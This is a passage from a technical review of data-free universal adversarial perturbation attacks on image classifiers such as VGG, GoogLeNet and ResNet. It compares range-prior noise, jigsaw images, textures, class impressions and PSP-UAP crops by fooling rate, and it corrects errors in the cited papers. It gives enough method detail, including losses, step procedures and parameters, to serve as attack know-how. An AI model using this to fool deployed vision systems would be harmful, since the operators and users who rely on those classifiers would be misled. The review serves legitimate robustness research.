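| ResNet-152 | 29.78% | 37.3% | 7.5 | 66.68% | 84.0% |
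| Mean | 57.6% | 69.2% | 11.7 | 81.3% | 84.7% |

The only fact about the training data that the range prior uses is an average pixel value. On average, it still closes 43% of the gap between the no-data attack and the 2016 attack. It closes 49% of the gap between the no-data attack and the same objective with training images.

The gains varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. CaffeNet and VGG-F had little room for improvement, since the no-data attack already changed about 85% of their labels. CaffeNet's gain of 2 points is also small enough that repeating the experiment might change it noticeably. When Lee and colleagues ran similar attacks five times each, the standard deviation on the attacked network was usually under 2 points.

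ResNet-152 had the most room for improvement, but the range-prior noise added only 7.5 points, about a fifth of the 36.9 that training images added. On VGG-19, the noise added more than two thirds as much as the images did. Noise with the right brightness lacks most of what over-firing needs to work well on ResNet-152.

The 43% also depends on using the 2016 attack as the benchmark, and that attack is not an upper limit. On GoogLeNet, over-firing with training images beat it by 5 points, and later full-data attacks have scored much higher on some networks. Measured against these stronger attacks, the range prior closes a smaller share of the gap.

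Measurements inside VGG-16 rank the attacks in the same order as the fooling rates do. The range prior raised the average relative shift at the input to the final classifying layer from 0.867 to 1.142, and training images raised it to 3.169. The range prior produced 12% of the total increase in the shift, compared with 55% of the increase in the fooling rate.

One reason may be that once an image is misclassified, pushing its features further increases the average shift but not the fooling rate. The direction of the shift may also matter, and only its length was measured. Either way, the average shift is a poor measure of how much a given piece of knowledge helps an attack.

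### How well the gain holds up

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019) report GD-UAP's fooling rates with and without the range prior on four networks. The prior adds 17.6 points on VGG-16, 12.0 on VGG-19, 17.6 on ResNet-50 and 10.7 on ResNet-152 (which they call ResNet-150). The gain seen in the 2018 experiment appears again, including on a network that experiment did not test.

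But this is only partly an independent check. Liu, Ji and colleagues write that they reproduced the baselines, yet both their VGG-16 figures and their VGG-19 figure without the prior match those of Mopuri and colleagues to two decimal places. With the prior, VGG-19 is at 52.67% in one paper and 64.67% in the other. VGG-19 has the largest gain in the table above, and using the lower figure would reduce the average gain over the six networks from 11.7 points to 9.7. Mopuri and colleagues give the average as 10 in their text.

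Absolute fooling rates vary even more between implementations. When Liu, Feng and colleagues reran GD-UAP, its fooling rate was 27 points above the 2018 range-prior figure on VGG-16 and 26 points below it on GoogLeNet. Both differences exceed the largest gain from the prior, so only comparisons within one set-up are much use for judging its value.

### The same noise with a different objective

An attack can have the right noise and still fail. On GoogLeNet, Mopuri and colleagues gave the same three kinds of input to the 2016 algorithm:

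| Input | Over-firing objective (GD-UAP) | Label-changing objective (2016 algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.62% | No convergence |
| Range-prior noise | 71.44% | 10.56% |
| Training images | 83.54% | 78.5% |

A random perturbation changes 10.29% of GoogLeNet's labels, so the range prior added practically nothing to the 2016 algorithm's performance. With training images, the two attacks differ by only 5 points.

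The way the 2016 algorithm works suggests a reason. It goes through its inputs one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change an input's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra push that does and adds it to the perturbation. With photographs, these pushes cross boundaries between classes that photographs fall into. GoogLeNet has to label noise too, but that label doesn't correspond to any object, and the nearest boundary may be far from any photograph. The noise images also resemble each other, so a few small pushes might change the labels of nearly all of them, leaving the algorithm little to add.

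Mopuri and colleagues give a shorter explanation of the failure, which is that perturbations computed on noise do not generalise to real images. Counting the label changes on the noise itself would test the longer explanation. If nearly all of those labels changed, the algorithm succeeded at its task, but changing the labels of noise was the wrong task. Over-firing avoids this problem because it never uses the label.

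It would be wrong to conclude that label-changing objectives can't use noise at all. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on Gaussian noise with a different label-changing loss:

Loss = cos( k(x), k(x + δ) ),

where k(x) is the full list of logits for input x and cos is the cosine similarity. Minimising this loss pushes the two lists of logits apart. Unlike the 2016 algorithm, it doesn't stop at the nearest boundary, because the loss can keep falling after the label has changed. It also uses the logits of all 1,000 classes, so it depends less on which label the noise happens to get.

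With this loss, the noise gave a fooling rate of 48.7% on GoogLeNet, far above 10.56% but well below the 71.44% that over-firing reached. On the other networks, the label-changing loss did better than over-firing did in 2018, with fooling rates of 76.1% versus 63.1% on VGG-16, 75.4% versus 64.7% on VGG-19, and 49.9% versus 37.3% on ResNet-152. The experiments used different set-ups, so the exact margins mean little. But the noise is clearly useful with more than one objective, and the 10.56% reflects the 2016 algorithm rather than label-changing attacks in general.

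### Pixel statistics or just noise?

The range prior gives the input a realistic brightness and spread, and it also changes the background from round to round. The changing background could help even if its statistics were wrong. In the no-data version the background is always zero, so the search may settle on a perturbation that works only with that background. Engineers similarly often add noise when they train networks, to discourage solutions that depend on one exact input. This form of regularisation requires no knowledge of the training data.

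Liu, Ji and colleagues tested an attack, UA, that offers a rough check. It also maximises activations, but in each round it switches off a random tenth of the network's units and averages the loss over ten such passes. This adds randomness without any facts about pixels. On VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, UA gained only 1 to 4 points over no-data GD-UAP, while range-prior noise gained 11 to 18. Adding the noise to UA, which was already random, still gained 7 to 21 points.

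These results suggest that the noise does more than regularise. The comparison is imperfect, because switching off units is a different kind of randomness from changing the input, and UA also updates the perturbation differently. On GoogLeNet, UA gained almost 10 points without noise, close to the 12.8 that Mopuri and colleagues got from the range prior, so regularisation may explain more of the range prior's gain on that network.

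Adding variety to the noise doesn't always help, either. When Lee and colleagues randomly rotated, scaled and shuffled the noise in GD-UAP and TRM-UAP, the average fooling rate over five networks fell for perturbations computed on ResNet-152. They argue that such transformations help only when the input has recognisable content to vary, which noise lacks. If the range prior helped mainly through regularisation, one would expect extra variety to raise the rate, or at least not lower it. The result also raises doubts about the random rotations in the original recipe, because Mopuri and colleagues do not report their effect separately.

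It is harder to separate the effect of the mean from that of the spread. Mopuri and colleagues did not try noise with a deliberately wrong mean, or a plain grey background with the right one. Yan and Tian's tests of IntriUAP suggest that the spread matters, since Gaussian noise with almost exactly the right mean did about 9 points worse on average than a background with ImageNet's mean and range. However, Zhang and colleagues got an average of 62.1% with flat images, which have no pixel noise, and 67.9% with Gaussian noise. A plausible brightness may therefore provide much of the benefit on its own, at least with their loss function.

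If so, knowing the exact mean might help very little against a model trained on ordinary photographs, because mid-grey is already a good guess. The exact value should matter more for a model trained on unusual images, such as scans that are mostly black, but the experiments with ImageNet classifiers cannot show how much more.

How much the noise helps also depends on what else the attacker has. Liu, Ji and colleagues made a texture of regularly repeated circles, which VGG-16 labels "honeycomb" with 100% confidence. Used as a perturbation without any optimisation, the texture changed 43.69% of VGG-16's labels, almost as many as no-data GD-UAP. They then started the optimisation from this texture instead of random values, and added a loss term that keeps the perturbation similar to it. Their full method, PD-UA, combines the texture with UA. The table gives each attack's fooling rate without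 the noise, then with it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 45.5% → 63.1% | 40.7% → 52.7% | 35.6% → 53.2% | 28.9% → 39.6% |
| UA | 48.5% → 65.7% | 41.7% → 61.5% | 38.9% → 59.7% | 32.9% → 39.8% |
| GD-UAP with texture | 51.6% → 65.0% | 46.8% → 52.5% | 63.7% → 56.7% | 50.4% → 44.2% |
| PD-UA | 53.1% → 70.7% | 49.0% → 65.0% | 65.8% → 63.5% | 53.5% → 46.4% |

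The noise raises the fooling rate on every network when it is used without the texture. Adding it to the texture still helps on the two VGG networks but lowers the fooling rate on both ResNets by 2 to 7 points. Liu, Ji and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the noise disrupts the regular pattern that makes the texture effective on ResNets, but they didn't test this.

The texture alone also raised fooling rates on the ResNets more than the noise alone did. On ResNet-152, it raised GD-UAP's rate by 21 points, about twice the gain from the noise, and it uses no measurements of the training images. An attacker who has such a texture and wants to fool a ResNet would do better without the range prior.

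## Which properties of real images must a stand-in image have?

Range-prior noise has the brightness of a photograph but not its layout. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, because most of them show the same bit of sky or wall. In unblurred noise with a standard deviation of 38, the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of about 54 (38 × √2), a fifth of the 0 to 255 scale. Photographs also have detail at several scales. This is usually measured by spatial frequency, which is low where brightness changes slowly, as in a clear sky, and high where it changes quickly, as in woven cloth.

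In their 2021 data-free attack, Zhang and colleagues mainly proposed computing the perturbation on jigsaw images, with Gaussian noise as a comparison. A jigsaw image is a patchwork of single-colour blocks of varying size. Like photographs, jigsaw images are smooth within small areas and mix spatial frequencies. If a 224-pixel row crosses eight blocks, only 7 of its 223 pairs of neighbouring pixels straddle an edge, and the other 97% are pairs of identical pixels. The program draws the images as it needs them, so the attacker doesn't have to collect or optimise anything beforehand.

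### A loss that needs no labels

Many attacks push the network's output away from the correct label, which a patchwork of coloured blocks doesn't have. The cosine loss, cos(k(x), k(x + δ)), needs no label because it compares the network's logits for an image x with its logits for the same image plus the perturbation δ.

Suppose a network has three classes and its logits for a clean image are (4, 3, 0). The table gives the loss for four possible outputs after the attacker adds δ.

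| Logits with δ added | Predicted class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | First, as before | 1.00 |
| (3, 4, 0) | Second | 0.96 |
| (0, 3, 4) | Third | 0.36 |
| (−4, −3, 0) | Third | −1.00 |

Doubling every logit leaves the loss at 1, so unlike over-firing, the attack gains nothing from a larger response alone. In the second row, the label has already changed but the loss has barely moved, so the optimisation continues. The extra margin this creates probably helps when the attacker moves from jigsaws to photographs, where the same perturbation may have a weaker effect.

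The algorithm is short. It draws a batch of images, averages the gradient of the loss over them, updates δ and clips it to the budget. A thousand rounds take about a minute on one graphics card. (The published version starts from δ = 0, where the similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is exactly zero. Anyone implementing it would do better to start from small random values.)

### Changing only the input

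Zhang and colleagues ran this attack with five kinds of artificial image, keeping the loss and the networks the same. This makes their experiment the best-controlled test available of which properties a stand-in image needs.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Flat images | Jigsaws, fixed frequency | Jigsaws, variable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.6% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
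| GoogLeNet | 40.3% | 48.7% | 39.9% | 78.6% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | 72.3% | 76.1% | 81.3% | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| VGG-19 | 64.4% | 75.4% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.2% | 49.9% | 29.9% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| Average | 61.4% | 67.9% | 62.1% | 79.4% | 84.1% |

Switching from uniform to Gaussian noise changes how the pixel values are distributed but adds no spatial structure. It raised the average by 6.5 points, with some gain on every network.

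Unlike noise, flat images are perfectly smooth and contain no detail. On average they did about as well as uniform noise, but their results varied by network. They beat Gaussian noise by 4 to 5 points on the two VGG networks and trailed it by 20 on ResNet-152. Smoothness alone evidently helps on some networks but makes very little difference on others.

Fixed-frequency jigsaws, which combine smooth areas with edges between them, scored 17 points higher than flat images and 11.5 higher than Gaussian noise. Varying the block size added another 4.7 points on average and helped every network, by 2 points on AlexNet and 9 on GoogLeNet.

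AlexNet is the main exception. Gaussian noise did slightly better on it than fixed-frequency jigsaws, and the best jigsaws beat the noise by only 1.6 points. The gain from Gaussian noise to variable-frequency jigsaws was largest on GoogLeNet, at 39 points. Without GoogLeNet, the average gain would be 10.5 points instead of 16.2.

The same change added 15.5 points on ResNet-152, but the network remained hard to fool. With real training images, the same loss reached 90.2% on it, 25 points more than with jigsaws. Zhang and colleagues note that their jigsaw attack averages 84.1%, matching the 82.5% of the 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which used training images. On ResNet-152, however, the 2016 attack was almost 19 points ahead.

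The experiment can't show which feature of the jigsaws makes them effective, because they differ from noise in having smooth areas, sharp edges and less high-frequency content all at once. Testing a smooth random pattern with detail at several scales but no sharp edges would help to separate these features. Zhang and colleagues thought that more sophisticated patterns might do better, but didn't look for them in their paper.

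### Why such crude pictures are enough

A patchwork of coloured blocks looks nothing like a dog or a tow truck, but this matters little because the perturbation dominates the network's response. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* had already found this dominance in 2020, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues summarises it by saying that the images act like noise relative to the perturbation. If so, the attack needs backgrounds that put the network in a realistic state, but what those backgrounds show is almost irrelevant.

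*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021) reports a more direct test in its supplementary material. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on photographs from a single class, "quilt", and measured the fooling rate on all 1,000 classes. It averaged 87.8% over the five networks, compared with 94.2% when the training images came from every class. The drop was again largest on ResNet-152, at 12.6 points. A patchwork quilt looks rather like a jigsaw image, and the two gave similar results. Real quilts beat variable-frequency jigsaws by only 3.7 points on average, and the jigsaws did better on GoogLeNet.

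The same experiment also tests an explanation for dominant labels, the classes into which universal perturbations send most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first reported these labels in 2016 and hypothesised that they "occupy large regions in the image space", which would make it easy to push a photograph into them. But VGG-16 almost never classified random noise as "brain coral", its dominant label, which counts against this hypothesis.

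But the noise test refutes a stronger claim than the original one, as Zhang and colleagues partly concede. They also assume that the size of a region is the only cause of dominance, and that a label's share of the images matches its share of the space. A region could instead be very wide in the few directions the network is most sensitive to and narrow in all the others, and random noise would mostly miss it.

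The single-class perturbations are better evidence, because the dominant label changed with the training class:

| Class of the training images | Dominant label |
|---|---|
| Carbonara | Brain coral |
| Quilt | Candle |
| Miniature pinscher | Irish wolfhound |
| Accordion | Peacock |
| Tow truck | Dome |
| Scoreboard | Pillow |
| Sussex spaniel | Timber wolf |
| Shield | German short-haired pointer |

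Repeated runs with the same class mostly gave the same dominant label, and eight classes led to eight different labels. The choice of training images therefore affects which label dominates, so the size of each label's region can't be the whole explanation. Large regions may still make some labels easier to reach.

Several labels can also play this role in attacks on sound recordings. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a small network that sorts recordings into twelve classes, most of them spoken commands. In nine of ten runs, the dominant label was "left", "unknown" or both. When they barred the algorithm from moving towards "left", "unknown" took over in nine runs. When they barred both, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The attack therefore doesn't depend on any one class, although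 an advocate of large regions could argue that the next-largest region takes over each time. Vadillo and colleagues also found that recordings already in the dominant class almost never changed label, which fits the idea that the perturbation adds evidence for that class to any recording.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, propose that the cause is neural collapse, which occurs at the end of training. The features just before the final layer become almost identical for all images of the same class, so one perturbation can move the whole class together. Ye and colleagues applied the cosine loss to these features instead of the logits. With training images, the fooling rate rose by about 1 point on four networks and by 5 on ResNet-152. After the attack, the features of perturbed images concentrated in a single new direction. Neural collapse explains quite well why images of one class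 move together, but the dominance of the perturbation still better explains why a thousand different classes move to the same place.

The choice of background matters even though the perturbation dominates the response, since the best jigsaws outperform uniform noise by 23 points. The images that resist attack may help explain why. Two perturbations computed separately for VGG-16 left 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images with their original labels, and 1,028 images were in both groups, compared with about 34 expected by chance. The resistant images tend to contain more edges, fine detail and repeated patterns, which presumably produce strong responses of their own.

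Noise doesn't seem to produce strong responses in the deeper layers. In the supplementary tests, faint uniform noise added to photographs affected VGG-16's activations only in the shallow layers. If a background of full-strength noise also has little effect on the deeper layers, a perturbation computed on it doesn't have to override strong activations there, and may fail on photographs where it does. Jigsaws with both large and small blocks would be a harder and more realistic test. Nobody has directly measured how these backgrounds affect the deeper layers, so this explanation is only a plausible reading of the results.

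### PD-UA: structure in the perturbation

An attacker can also put image-like structure into the perturbation itself. PD-UA, the 2019 attack by Liu, Ji and colleagues, does this with the texture of repeated circles that was so effective on ResNets. They justify the attack's other half, switching off random units, as representing uncertainty about the model's parameters, and the texture as representing uncertainty that comes with the task and stays the same from image to image. They chose a texture because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture to recognise things.

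The loss term that keeps the perturbation similar to the texture comes from texture synthesis. It compares which features occur together in the perturbation and in the texture, regardless of where they occur. The circles can therefore appear in different places in the perturbation, as long as they keep their general character.

On ResNet-50, the fooling rate ranged from 45.8% to 65.8% depending on the texture, across eight patterns built from circles, lines, squares, triangles and diamonds. The pattern with seven circles to a row did best, and even the worst pattern's rate was about 7 percentage points higher than that of the same attack without a texture.

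Liu, Ji and colleagues also conclude that a universal perturbation should consist mainly of low frequencies, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They smoothed each update to the perturbation with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and then replaced that filter with what they call a high-pass filter. The fooling rate fell from 65.8% to 49.5% on ResNet-50 and from 53.1% to 49.7% on VGG-16. However, the second filter's weights are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so it passes areas of constant value at full strength. A true high-pass filter cancels those areas because its weights add up to zero. The test shows that the choice of filter makes a big difference on ResNet-50, but it doesn't compare low frequencies with high ones.

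Readers who meet PD-UA in later papers should also check which version the figures describe. The original paper reports one set of results without range-prior noise and another with it. Zhang and colleagues keep the two apart. Liu, Feng and colleagues, in their 2023 comparison, and Lee and colleagues, in theirs of 2025, both print a single row that combines them:

| PD-UA figures | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
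|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without the noise | 53.09% | 48.95% | 53.51% | 67.12% |
| Original, with the noise | 70.69% | 64.98% | 46.39% | Not reported |
| Single row in the two later papers | 70.69% | 64.98% | 46.39% | 67.12% |

No version of PD-UA produced the results in the last row. Compared with the version without noise, the row understates the attack's strength by 7 points on ResNet-152 and overstates it by 16 to 18 points on the VGGs. The ranking is still correct, because the jigsaw attack beats the better of the two PD-UA versions by 12 to 22 points on every network in the table.

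### Procedural noise and recognisable content

Other tests of spatial structure have also concerned the perturbation more than the background. Procedural noise is the kind of random pattern that graphics software uses to draw clouds or marble. One type, Perlin noise, blends random values smoothly between grid points, and another, Gabor noise, adds up many small kernels at random positions. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) observes that optimised universal perturbations look like such patterns and proposes using the patterns directly as perturbations. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports better results with two related types, Simplex and Worley noise. The attack in *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) computes a small patch of texture and repeats it across the whole image, which raised fooling rates for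 attacks with and without data.

These results support the view that networks are sensitive to repeated textures, as PD-UA's circles had suggested. They don't show that such textures would make good backgrounds. Comparing Perlin noise with jigsaws as backgrounds under the cosine loss would show whether hard edges matter, because Perlin noise has none.

Later attacks have mostly kept the jigsaw images, with adjustments. The supplementary material for *TRM-UAP* (2023) shows its jigsaw images at frequency settings from 1 to 20, and *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses the same approach.

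Lee and colleagues argue instead that noise and jigsaws lack semantic content, meaning features that a network associates with particular objects. Their attack, PSP-UAP, takes this content from the unfinished perturbation. They noticed that a network can assign different classes to different parts of one perturbation. For example, DenseNet-121 labelled a whole perturbation "safe", but labelled crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". In each round, the attack adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out ten regions, enlarges them to full size and uses them as the stand-in images. It gives more weight to the crops for which the perturbation has changed the network's output least.

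PSP-UAP averages a fooling rate of 89.95% on the five networks, about 6 points more than the cosine attack with jigsaws. The difference is greatest on ResNet-152, at 85.65% versus 65.35%, while on GoogLeNet the jigsaw attack scores 6 points higher. The two attacks have different objectives, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the inputs. But when Lee and colleagues replaced only the noise in their own attack with crops of the perturbation, the fooling rate of perturbations computed on ResNet-152 rose. Semantic content therefore seems to help on the network where jigsaws do worst.

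A stand-in need not be made from anything that looks like an image to a person. Lee and colleagues' comparison includes the data-free version of AT-UAP, a 2022 attack that starts from random noise and applies an ordinary adversarial attack to it. It averages 87.95%, higher than the jigsaw attack. On ResNet-152 it reaches 73.15%, compared with 49.9% for plain Gaussian noise with the cosine loss.

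## What does knowledge of the classes add?

Jigsaw images resemble photographs in some statistics, but they don't show anything a classifier has learned to recognise. An attacker with the weights can make images that the network does recognise, because the weights contain a description of every class.

The easiest part of this description to read is in the last layer, which turns the features h of an image into one logit per class:

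logit of class k = wₖ·h + bₖ.

Here wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is a constant. For features of a given length, the logit is largest when h points in the same direction as wₖ, so wₖ works as a template for the class. The earlier layers determine which images produce such features. The attacker therefore has to use the whole network to search for an image with a high logit for class k, but doesn't need a photograph of the class or its name.

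### Making class impressions

In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu make class impressions one at a time. The program starts from uniform noise between 0 and 255 and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class c:

class impression for c = the image x that maximises logit_c(x).

They maximise the logit rather than the confidence because the confidence can rise without the image becoming more like the chosen class. If the chosen class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 1, the confidence is 73%. Lowering the other class's logit to −1 raises the confidence to 95% without changing the chosen class's logit.

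A search like this can also find an image that the network stops assigning to the class after a slight change. To prevent this, the program varies the image at random while optimising it. It rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, rescales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.025, shifts its colours and crops it. It also adds uniform noise between −10 and 10, the range allowed for the later attack. Photographs mostly keep their labels under noise of this size, and the impressions should too.

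Before each search, the program picks a target confidence at random between 0.55 and 0.99, and it stops when the network's confidence in the class reaches the target. About half the impressions therefore have a target below 0.77. The variation is meant to imitate a real dataset, in which some photographs are harder to recognise than others.

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu made ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for a total of 10,000, the same as the number of photographs in the 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Impressions of the same class differ because each starts from different noise. Those for "squirrel monkey", for example, contain different patterns related to the animal, scattered across the image in several orientations. The impressions don't look like photographs and weren't meant to. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu argue that the network only has to respond to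 an image as it would to a photograph, which means giving it a confident label.

### From impressions to perturbations

With these images, the attacker can use a label-changing objective. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu trained a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbations. It takes ten random numbers between −1 and 1 and expands them through five layers to the size of an image. The last step limits every entry to between −10 and 10, so the output always stays within the budget.

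The generator's training minimises the sum of two losses, with equal weight. The fooling loss is

L_fool = −log( 1 − p_c(x + δ) ),

where c is the label that the target network gives to the clean impression x, and p_c is its confidence in that label after the attacker adds δ. The loss is 2.30 at a confidence of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%. Most of the pressure therefore falls on impressions that still keep their original label, and little remains to be gained once the confidence is low.

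The diversity loss stops the generator from producing the same perturbation every time. For each impression, the program adds two of the generated perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂, and compares the network's two lists of confidences:

L_diversity = −distance( p(x + δ₁), p(x + δ₂) ), summed over the impressions in the batch.

This loss is lower when perturbations push the same impression towards different classes. On VGG-F, 95% of the labels after the attack fell into 212 classes, compared with 173 for the 2016 attack. The 212 figure comes from averaging over ten generated perturbations, which may itself have widened the spread.

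### How much class impressions helped

*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* reports a mean white-box fooling rate of 76.4% over six networks. Fast Feature Fool, the no-data attack of 2017, averaged 56.6%, and the paper gives 84.7% for the 2016 attack.

These means need small corrections. The paper prints two figures for VGG-19, 72.84% and 69.45%. Its full grid of results shows that 69.45% is the rate of the VGG-19 perturbations against VGG-16, so the white-box rate is 72.84% and the mean is 77.0%. The paper also lists some of the 2016 attack's rates under the wrong networks. The original validation rates from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues average 84.3%. (The 2016 rates that the GD-UAP paper prints beside the range prior have the same mix-up. It matters only for VGG-19, where the correct rate is 77.8% instead of 80.8%.)

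| Network | Fast Feature Fool | Range prior (GD-UAP) | Class impressions | 2016 attack, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 63.1% | 71.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 64.7% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 37.3% | 60.7% | 84.0% |
| Mean | 56.6% | 69.2% | 77.0% | 84.3% |

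Class impressions' 20-point gain over Fast Feature Fool overstates the value of knowing the classes, because range-prior noise, which uses no class information, closes more than half of that gap. Class impressions beat the noise by 23 points on ResNet-152 but by an average of less than 5 points on the other five networks.

The attack also replaced the over-firing objective with a label-changing one, so even these gains may not all come from the images. The cosine attack on plain Gaussian noise also uses a label-changing objective, so it provides a rough comparison. Its fooling rates were 3 to 5 points higher than those of class impressions on VGG-16 and VGG-19, but 27 points lower on GoogLeNet and 11 points lower on ResNet-152. The change of objective could therefore explain the whole improvement on the two VGG networks.

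Zhang and colleagues compared jigsaws with class impressions on five networks, and jigsaws with the cosine loss did better on all five, by 2 to 18 points. They also point out that class impressions take more computing to make. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), a paper on reconstructing images from vision transformers, reports that such methods can take up to several hours to produce a few hundred images on a high-end graphics card.

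The losses differ here too, so the comparison doesn't show that jigsaws are better images than class impressions. The generator also had to produce many different perturbations, which probably weakened its attack. Running the cosine attack on class impressions would settle the question, and would be easy for anyone who already had the impressions.

### Data impressions: using the similarity between classes

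A class impression is an image of one class only, whereas a network often spreads its confidence over several similar classes when it labels a photograph. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, read these similarities from the last layer. The similarity between classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

C(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ / ( ‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖ ).

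Suppose a network with two features and one spare has the templates (2, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, 2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "truck". The similarity between cat and dog is 4/5 = 0.8, and the similarity between either animal and truck is 0. The row for cat is then (1, 0.8, 0).

The attacker uses this row to draw lists of confidences from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one. In the example, the draws average about 56% cat, 44% dog and almost no truck. A scaling factor β controls how much the draws differ from this average. Most draws are close to it when β is large, but when β is very small, nearly every draw is almost all cat or almost all dog. Nayak and colleagues made half of their images with β = 1 and half with β = 0.1.

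For each list of confidences drawn, the program starts from a noise image and adjusts the pixels until the network's confidences match the list. The resulting image is called a data impression. Class impressions are the special case in which the list gives all the confidence to one class.

Nayak and colleagues then trained the same kind of generator, with the same two losses, on both sorts of image:

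| Network and dataset | Class impressions | Data impressions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.18% | 94.23% | 4.1 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 91.29% | 96.37% | 5.1 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 91.10% | 96.45% | 5.4 |

Unlike the comparison with jigsaws, this one changes only the images, and data impressions do better all three times. But the result is hard to extend to ImageNet. These datasets contain small pictures in ten equally common classes. A perturbation that sent every picture to one class would score about 90%, because a tenth of the pictures were already in that class. Class impressions were therefore close to the limit for an attack with a single dominant label, and the extra 4 to 5 points must come from also changing the labels of pictures in the dominant class. With 1,000 classes that limit is 99.9%, so an attack on an ImageNet network has much more room to improve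 without changing those labels.

The comparison also doesn't show that the similarities themselves help. Data impressions have more varied confidences than class impressions, and this variety might help even if the program chose the secondary classes at random.

Nayak and colleagues also used these images to train a small network to copy a larger one, which gives some idea of how much of the training data the images preserve. On MNIST, the small network reached an accuracy of 98.8% with data impressions and 99.3% with the real training images. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are more complex, it reached 69.6% with data impressions and 80.1% with the real images. They acknowledge that data impressions look nothing like the training data.

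*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) attributes this general problem to the vast number of possible images, which a search guided by a classifier alone can't narrow down enough. The paper proposes steering a text-to-image generator until the statistics of its images match those stored in the classifier. These images are closer to the original training set and would be an obvious choice for an attack. But the generator was trained on real photographs, so an attacker using it would have something more like a proxy dataset than the weights alone.

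### PSP-UAP: crops of the perturbation

PSP-UAP, the 2025 attack by Lee and colleagues, takes its class content from crops of the unfinished perturbation. The perturbation starts as random noise, and each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a sheet of noise and add the current perturbation δ to it.
2. Cut ten random regions from the sum and enlarge each to the full input size. These crops take the place of photographs.
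3. Transform each crop by rotating it by up to 6 degrees, rescaling it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cutting it into four blocks and shuffling them.
4. Run each transformed crop through the network with and without δ, and compute a weight from the difference between the outputs.
5. Compute an over-firing loss on the crops with δ added, update δ to lower it, and clip δ to the budget.

As in GD-UAP, the program halts when the fooling rate stops improving.

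If P is the list of confidences for crop n without δ, and Q is the list with δ, the weight is

wₙ = 1 / KL(P ‖ Q),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. Suppose that P is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If adding δ to one crop gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the divergence is 0.027 and the weight is 37. If adding it to another crop gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the divergence is 1.17 and the weight is 0.86. The crop that δ hardly affects counts about 44 times as much. In practice, the temperature setting softens such extreme ratios by making the confidences more even.

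The paper then combines the weights with the activations, where Aᵢ stands for the activations in layer i and T for the transformation:

Loss = −Σ log( wₙ × ‖Aᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂ ), summed over the crops n and the layers i.

As printed, this formula doesn't do what the paper describes. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a fixed weight inside it only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the direction of the update. If the program also took the gradient of the weight, the loss would reward smaller changes in the network's output. The code presumably applies the weights in some other way, since Lee and colleagues found that the weights made a difference.

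### Which parts of PSP-UAP matter

Lee and colleagues tested each component on perturbations computed on ResNet-152. Crops alone did better than noise, adding either the weights or the transformations raised the fooling rate further, and adding both raised it most. They measured the results mostly on four other networks, along with ResNet-152 itself, so the results reflect transfer more than white-box strength.

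The most informative test used the same transformations in the GD-UAP and TRM-UAP attacks. Applying them to plain noise had lowered the average fooling rate. Applying them to crops of the perturbation instead raised it well above that of the original attacks, and adding the weights raised it further. This fits Lee and colleagues' view that transformations need recognisable content to work on.

The gains were less consistent on other networks. In supplementary tests, Lee and colleagues found that crops helped less on AlexNet, and that the weights alone lowered some of the rates for perturbations computed on VGG-19 and Inception-v3. The transformations helped white-box attacks less than transfer attacks, and sometimes slightly lowered the white-box rate. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the loss includes the early layers, whose features change most when an image is rotated or rescaled.

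The number of crops per round mattered little. PSP-UAP still beat the other data-free attacks with only one. However, the program draws a new crop each round, so the perturbation is still exposed to many different crops over thousands of rounds.

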